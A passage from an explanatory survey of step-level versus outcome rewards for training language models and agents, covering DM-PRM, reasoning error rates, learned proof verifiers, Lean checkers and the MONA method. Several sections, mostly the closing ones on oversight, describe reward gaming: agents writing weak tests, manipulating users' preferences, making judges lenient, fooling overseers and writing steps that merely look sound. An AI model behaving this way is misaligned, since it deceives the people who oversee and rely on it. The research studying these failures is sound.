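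Adding DM-PRM to GRPO also made learning faster. GRPO with DM-PRM reached 80% on ALFWorld's validation tasks by iteration 70. GiGPO reached 80% by iteration 120, and GRPO alone never did. Scoring took under 2% of the training time and cost less than $20 per run. The improved agent finished its tasks sooner, so an ALFWorld run took over a third fewer environment steps than with GRPO alone and less time overall.

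The method needed adjustment for each environment. An untrained WebShop agent usually buys the wrong product, so purchases scored low and searches scored high. Under the formula above, the agent learned to browse more and buy less. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing each step only with steps of the same kind, such as purchases with purchases, and by lowering $w$ from 1 to 0.3.

A simple rule did not work as well as the decision model in a test on ALFWorld. The rule rewarded every valid step that had some effect and wasn't a repeat, and the agent learned to look around, check its inventory and examine objects. After 60 iterations it succeeded on 11.4% of the tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for plain GRPO and 72.1% for DM-PRM. Each method was run only once.

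DM-PRM had more help than its "zero-shot" description suggests. The decision model reads a log that includes whether the episode succeeded, and the ALFWorld question states which kinds of step count as useful. The runs were also fairly short, so it's unclear whether longer training would teach the agent to exploit the decision model.

ProVer, the method in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), uses fresh rollouts to train agents with less computation. Testing every state, as VinePPO does, would require repeatedly restoring the environment and playing each episode to its end. ProVer instead proposes decisions that may have been pivotal, then verifies them against outcomes and assigns credit accordingly. With eight continuations per test, checking five decisions in a fifty-step episode takes 40 continuations, while checking every state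 takes 400. The paper tests Qwen3.5 models with 2 and 4 billion parameters on ALFWorld, WebShop and a search-based question-answering task, and reports that selective checking is effective and efficient.

Other work on agents is more cautious about dense rewards. *Lean4AgenticRL* warns that rewards for individual tool calls can fail to reflect broader progress and may even make training worse. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-horizon agents, cites evidence that the best reward design depends on model size. Smaller models benefited from staged rewards and extra exploration, while larger ones learned faster with simpler dense rewards. The large gains for a 1.5-billion-parameter agent may therefore not carry over to larger agents.

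### Gains and compute

Two training runs with the same number of updates can use different amounts of compute. *SAGE* (2026) describes a typical setup, in which a run with a PRM uses the same rollout budget, decoding limits and training schedule as GRPO. Matching these settings doesn't account for the compute used to train the PRM and score rollouts with it.

The table lists gains over training on outcomes alone, in percentage points unless it says otherwise.

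| Method | Policy size | Source of step credit | Gain | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip and Delta | 1.5B, 7B | PRM with Monte Carlo labels | −0.4 to +0.9 | PRM extra |
| PURE | 1.5B, 7B | PRM with human labels | +2.7 to +5.0 | PRM extra; best checkpoints |
| PRIME | 7B | Implicit PRM, retrained | +4.1 | Same updates, each 28% longer |
| VPPO | 4B, 8B | First error found by a PRM | +1.4 to +1.9 | Updates about 10% longer |
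| Video-editing agent | 9B | Judging model, faded out | +3.4 on a 100-point scale | Same updates; judge extra |
| VinePPO | 1.1B, 7B | Fresh rollouts | Up to 3 times faster than PPO | Compared by wall-clock time |
| Fu and colleagues, GSM-Infinite | 1.7B | Reference solutions | −3.2, +33.1 and +10.0, by problem length | Same training tokens; judge extra |
| DM-PRM with GRPO | 1.5B | Yes-or-no model | +23.7 on ALFWorld (familiar rooms), +13.1 on WebShop | Same iterations; less time on ALFWorld |

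Reference matching was compared at equal training tokens, and PROF, the filtering method, still led by almost 2% at equal estimated compute. VinePPO, PRIME and DM-PRM on ALFWorld were ahead in measured time. The comparisons in the other rows don't match compute, and no row includes all the work involved, such as producing the reference solutions or training the decision model.

The largest policy in the table has 9 billion parameters, while DeepSeek's developers made their choice for a model with 671 billion. None of these experiments tests whether step scores would have helped at that scale.

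## Whether the reasoning becomes sound as well as the answer

Most comparisons of step-level and outcome-only training count right answers, which can't show whether the reasoning became sound. Solution B to the pencil question, for example, reaches 13 through two errors that cancel. If a policy stops writing solutions like B and writes correct derivations instead, its accuracy doesn't change. The difference matters to anyone who uses the steps. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) gives the examples of education, debugging and tool-using agents, where one wrong step can do damage even if the final answer is right.

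To measure soundness, researchers take solutions with right answers and have people or another model check the steps. The *reasoning error rate* is the share of these solutions that contain at least one wrong step. Researchers leave out solutions with wrong answers because an answer check already catches those.

### The first direct comparison

Uesato and colleagues measured this in 2022 on GSM8K, using a 70-billion-parameter language model. They started from two versions of the model: one had five worked examples in its prompt, and the other was fine-tuned on the human-written solutions in GSM8K. The fine-tuning counts as process feedback because the model learns to imitate every step.

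They then applied expert iteration, a simpler kind of reinforcement learning than PPO or GRPO. The policy writes 96 samples per question, a rule selects some of them, and the policy is fine-tuned on the selection, for up to five rounds. They compared three selection rules:

- The answer rule selects from the solutions with the right final answer.
- The outcome-model rule keeps the solution that scores highest under a reward model trained on final answers.
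- The PRM rule builds a solution one step at a time, each time keeping the best of 96 candidate steps.

The PRM learned from human labels on 1,560 solutions. At test time, each policy generated 96 solutions per question, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them. Annotators then marked the steps of 200 solutions with correct answers for each method.

| Starting point | Selection rule in training | Choice at test time | Answer error | Reasoning error |
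|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | Answer | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | None | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human solutions | Answer | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Five examples | Answer | Outcome model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | None | Outcome model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Five examples | Outcome model | Outcome model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions | Outcome model | Outcome model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
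| Human solutions | PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two rows are the clearest comparison of the two kinds of feedback. Their answer errors are almost the same, but the policy trained on answers alone has a much higher reasoning error. One of its solutions contains the claim that "there are 2 days in a day" but still reaches the right number of face masks.

The annotators often disagreed, so these rates are rough. The 19.8% is an average over annotators. It would be 7.9% if a solution counted as flawed only when both annotators found an error, and 31.7% if one was enough. For the policy trained on human solutions, the figures are 4.8% and 18.0%, so its rate is lower under either standard.

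The paper's best-known result, a fall in reasoning error from 14.0% to 3.4%, is not a comparison of process feedback with outcome feedback. The 14.0% comes from earlier work that prompted PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, with a few examples. The 3.4% comes from the 70-billion-parameter model after fine-tuning on human solutions and reinforcement learning against the outcome model, which was also used to select among its solutions. The best policy trained against the PRM had a reasoning error of 3.8%, a difference of less than one solution in 200.

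The outcome model did so well because it had largely learned to check steps. Its training label for every step was whether the final answer was right, yet its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model finds it easier to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer internally.

An outcome model of this kind can therefore give a low score to a solution like B, even though B's training label is 1. That score would be wrong according to the label but useful for training. When Uesato and colleagues replaced the answer rule with the outcome model, starting from the five-example policy, reasoning error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that this result may not hold in other subjects, because wrong steps in grade-school mathematics rarely lead to right answers.

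### Flawed solutions under outcome training

On harder problems, wrong steps lead to right answers more often. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected three open models' solutions to competition problems, kept those with right answers, and used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to check the reasoning. The Qwen model found flaws in 20% to 40% of them. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on final answers alone. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its right answers that came from flawed reasoning stayed near 30%.

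These rates depend on how strict the judge is. In the same paper, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM caught most flawed solutions but rejected many sound ones, often over trivial matters such as an unsimplified fraction.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, defend outcome rewards. Let $p$ be the share of solutions with sound reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that a sound solution has the right answer, and $\beta$ the same chance for an unsound one. In a large GRPO group whose rewards have standard deviation $\sigma$, the average advantages are

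$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{ for sound solutions,} \qquad -\frac{p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{ for unsound ones.}$$

As long as sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does ($\alpha > \beta$), the update favours it on average. With $p = 0.4$, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the average advantage is +0.72 for sound solutions and −0.48 for unsound ones. But a third of the right answers in this example come from unsound reasoning, and each gets an advantage of +0.92, the same as a right answer reached by sound reasoning. Wen and colleagues expect $\beta$ to fall during training, but it would rise if the policy learned better shortcuts.

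They also compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after outcome-based training, counting a success only when a judging model approved the reasoning as well as the answer. The trained model did better at every number of samples up to 1,024.

This is compatible with Ding and colleagues' finding that a constant 30% of right answers have flawed reasoning. If accuracy doubles from 30% to 60% and that proportion stays the same, the share of all solutions that are both right and sound also doubles, from 21% to 42%. In that case, outcome training produces more sound solutions, but a right answer is no stronger evidence of sound reasoning than before.

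*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) reports a more favourable result for outcome training on logic problems. In an audit of 1,768 right-answer rollouts from a policy trained only on final answers, 94.6% of the individual steps followed logically, compared with 98.2% for a model trained on correct proofs. Rollouts had about 50 steps each, so the average one still contained nearly three steps that didn't follow. The earlier steps supported the final answer in 89.4% of the rollouts, compared with 97.7% for the model trained on proofs.

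Training a model only on valid solutions doesn't guarantee that its reasoning will be sound. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch this way, without reinforcement learning, on synthetic word problems where a program could check every step. On problems no longer than those in training, right answers almost always came with valid steps. On the longest test problems, 31.6% of the right answers had invalid steps. More than half of those invalid solutions had correct arithmetic but used the wrong quantities. All arithmetic in these problems is modulo 23, which makes right answers by luck more likely than in ordinary mathematics.

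### Rewards that penalise flawed solutions

Ding and colleagues changed the reward to 1 for a sound solution with the right answer, 0 for a flawed one with the right answer, and −1 for a wrong answer. Under GRPO, this reward can reinforce flawed solutions that reach the right answer when the policy is weak, and discourage them as it improves. If a group of eight has two sound solutions, two flawed ones and four wrong ones, the mean reward is −0.25, so the flawed solutions have a positive advantage. With four sound, two flawed and two wrong, the mean is +0.25, so the flawed ones have a negative advantage.

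A 4-billion-parameter model trained to find errors supplied the verdicts for the new reward. This reward lowered the share of responses with flawed reasoning and improved accuracy on two years of the AIME and on GPQA-Diamond, while adding less than 20% to the training time. The measurement of flawed reasoning isn't independent, because the Qwen judge used for it had also labelled the error-finding model's training data, but a manual check also favoured the new reward.

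*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) classifies the flaws in solutions with correct answers from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with outcome rewards. In some solutions, the model tested a few cases and then stated a general rule. In others, it divided by a quantity without checking that it wasn't zero. Another flaw is the "miracle step", where the correct result appears after reasoning that doesn't lead to it.

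Memorised answers may explain some of the miracle steps. When the team made the model answer without any working, the right answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps, compared with 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws.

Their remedy was a reward model that scores the whole solution from 0 to 10 against a list of requirements that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for that problem. The team trained one policy on this reward and another on whether the final answer was correct, then counted a problem as solved if at least one of 1,024 samples had both a right answer and reasoning that Gemini approved. On the 2024 AIME, the rubric-trained policy solved 62.6% of the problems and the outcome-trained one 26.7%. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50.

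The first of these results depends heavily on the judge, because one mistaken approval in 1,024 samples is enough to count a problem as solved. If a problem yields 50 right answers with flawed reasoning and the judge has an independent 5% chance of approving each, there is a 92% chance that it approves at least one. Gemini also helped to train the reward model, although human checks found no bias towards the rubric-trained policy.

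Neither of these methods gives separate credit to each step. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compares process and outcome rewards directly, using a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. A reward that was nine-tenths process and one-tenth outcome led to a trace-validity score of 0.60, against 0.40 for outcome alone. The process reward alone often led to long solutions that contradicted themselves, even though the individual steps looked plausible.

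### Proofs and DeepSeekMath-V2

DeepSeek checked final answers when training R1, but that isn't possible for proofs, where the question already gives the conclusion and the task is to supply the argument. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) instead trained a language model to verify proofs and used its scores as the reward.

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults, and gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Mathematicians scored an initial set of proofs. If $s$ is the mathematician's score and $s'$ the verifier's, the verifier's reward is $1 - |s' - s|$, provided its output has the required format.

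Under this reward, a verifier that correctly scores a bad proof 0 earns full reward even if every fault it lists is imaginary. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed faults exist and justify the score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by this judgement, $R_{\text{meta}}$, raised the average quality of its criticisms from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier also measured that quality, so the gain may partly reflect the verifier learning what the meta-verifier rates highly.

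The proof-writing policy must submit a proof together with an assessment of it. Its reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\,R_{\text{meta}},$$

where $s$ is now the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the policy's own score, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the quality of its self-assessment. A policy that writes a fatally flawed proof and calls it perfect gets 0. If it accurately describes the flaws, it gets 0.24. A sound proof with an accurate assessment gets 1. All of this is a reward for reasoning, but it applies to the proof as a whole and doesn't tell the algorithm which steps to reinforce.

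As the policy improved, its errors became harder to find, so Shao and colleagues ran the verifier many times on each new proof and used the meta-verifier to confirm the faults it reported. If the verifier has a 10% chance of finding a particular error in one reading, it has a 99.9% chance of finding it at least once in 64 independent readings. Repeated readings don't help with an error that the verifier never recognises. In the last two rounds of training, labels produced this way replaced human ones entirely, and they agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks.

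For the hardest problems, the policy kept a pool of candidate proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Human experts graded the final proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90.

The expert grading makes these results good evidence that a learned verifier can support strong proof-writing. They don't show how much of the performance comes from the training reward, because the system also used a lot of computation at test time and the paper reports no matching run with a different reward.

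### Formal proof checkers

An exact proof checker such as Lean can replace the learned verifier. It accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules, so persuasive wording has no effect. Shao and colleagues note that Seed-Prover, a system that writes formal proofs, also solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad.

The checker doesn't test whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone translates the last step of the pencil question using whole-number division, which rounds down in Lean. Lean will accept both 39 ÷ 3 = 13 and 40 ÷ 3 = 13, so a solution with one pencil too many still passes. Finding this mistake requires comparing the formal version with the original question.

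Sound reasoning can also fail Lean's check because of an error in translation. To build its training data, *LeanPRM* has a language model write each step of a proof in both prose and Lean, without feedback from Lean. Lean finds the first formal step that fails, and a second model decides whether the error is in the mathematics or the code. The second model also checks that successful formal proofs match their prose.

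In an audit of the unfiltered data, a Claude model disputed 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct but found no error in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. The developers then removed proofs whose first failure came from the formalisation. Some label noise remains. In each of the two largest categories of errors classed as mathematical, the Claude model judged 13 of 30 rejected steps to be sound.

The data are still useful. A 4-billion-parameter verifier trained on them scored 66.4% on a benchmark of graded Olympiad-level proofs, compared with 57.0% for one trained on PRM800K. Claude Fable 5.1, prompted without special training, scored 85.4% on the same benchmark. The PRM800K verifier did better on *ProcessBench*, scoring 83.0 to the other verifier's 74.9. The developers tested their verifier on grading and selecting proofs, which exploits its errors less than training a policy against it would.

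*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) puts a formal checker inside the training loop for logic problems. The policy, PROOF-R1, must state each step's conclusion, the earlier statements it depends on, and the rule it uses. A solver then looks for a situation in which those earlier statements are true and the conclusion is false. If none exists, the conclusion follows.

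Suppose managers and engineers have access to a building, and Alex is an engineer but not a manager. The step "Alex is not a manager, so Alex has no access" fails because the solver finds a case in which Alex has access. Later steps can't rely on the rejected conclusion.

A valid step earns 1 if it also follows its stated rule and makes progress, and less if it fails either condition. The reward for the final answer goes only to steps the answer depends on, so a true but irrelevant remark gets none of it. The method improved answer accuracy on three benchmarks with four models, and its steps passed formal checks more often than those of competing methods. The problems' premises were already in formal logic, which avoids most of the translation difficulty.

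### Rewarding steps that people can approve

Safety is another argument for supervising reasoning. In a 2022 essay, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought argued for supervising the process a system follows instead of its outcomes. Uesato and colleagues cite the essay for the concern that a system optimised only for outcomes may adopt strategies that people find hard to understand.

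Another argument for process-based feedback is that it doesn't encourage tampering, such as manipulating users' preferences. An assistant trained to maximise its users' total satisfaction could gain by steering them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action separately, a later change in their preferences doesn't raise the reward for the action that caused it.

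This protection depends on how the algorithm assigns credit. When PPO or GRPO adds later step scores to an earlier step's return, the earlier step gets credit for anything it does to raise those scores, including making the judge more lenient. Monte Carlo labels also weaken the argument because they are based on a step's results, so nobody has to understand the step.

*MONA* (2025) turns the idea into a training method. At each step $t$, the agent maximises only

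$$r_t^{I} + r_t^{A},$$

where $r_t^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r_t^{A}$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer recognises as useful.

Suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program, with a reward if the tests pass. Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach it to write weak tests, because they make the later reward easier to get. Under *MONA*'s objective, the agent is rewarded for the tests only through their immediate reward and the overseer's approval, so weak tests bring no advantage unless the overseer approves them. The agent can still learn to fool the overseer within a single step, which the paper describes as an easier problem.

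One objection to process feedback is that it limits the agent to strategies the overseer can appreciate. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip design, where an outcome reward needs only measurements such as power consumption, while process feedback needs people who understand good layouts. Mang and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk with their fixed reward model, which may give low scores to valid reasoning unlike any in its training data.

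*DeepSeekMath-V2* shows that the limit can rise if the verifier improves along with the policy. But its last training rounds used no human labels, so they involved less of the human understanding that motivated the argument for oversight.

Another objection is that a policy may learn to write steps that merely look good, as in the earlier experiment where part of the gain in PRM score came from style. Ding and colleagues saw a related problem when they rewarded the proportion of correct steps before the first error: the policy learned to write only the steps it was confident about and skip the uncertain ones. Each remaining step could be judged correct even though the argument had gaps. Optimizing the written reasoning can also make it less informative about what the model is actually doing.
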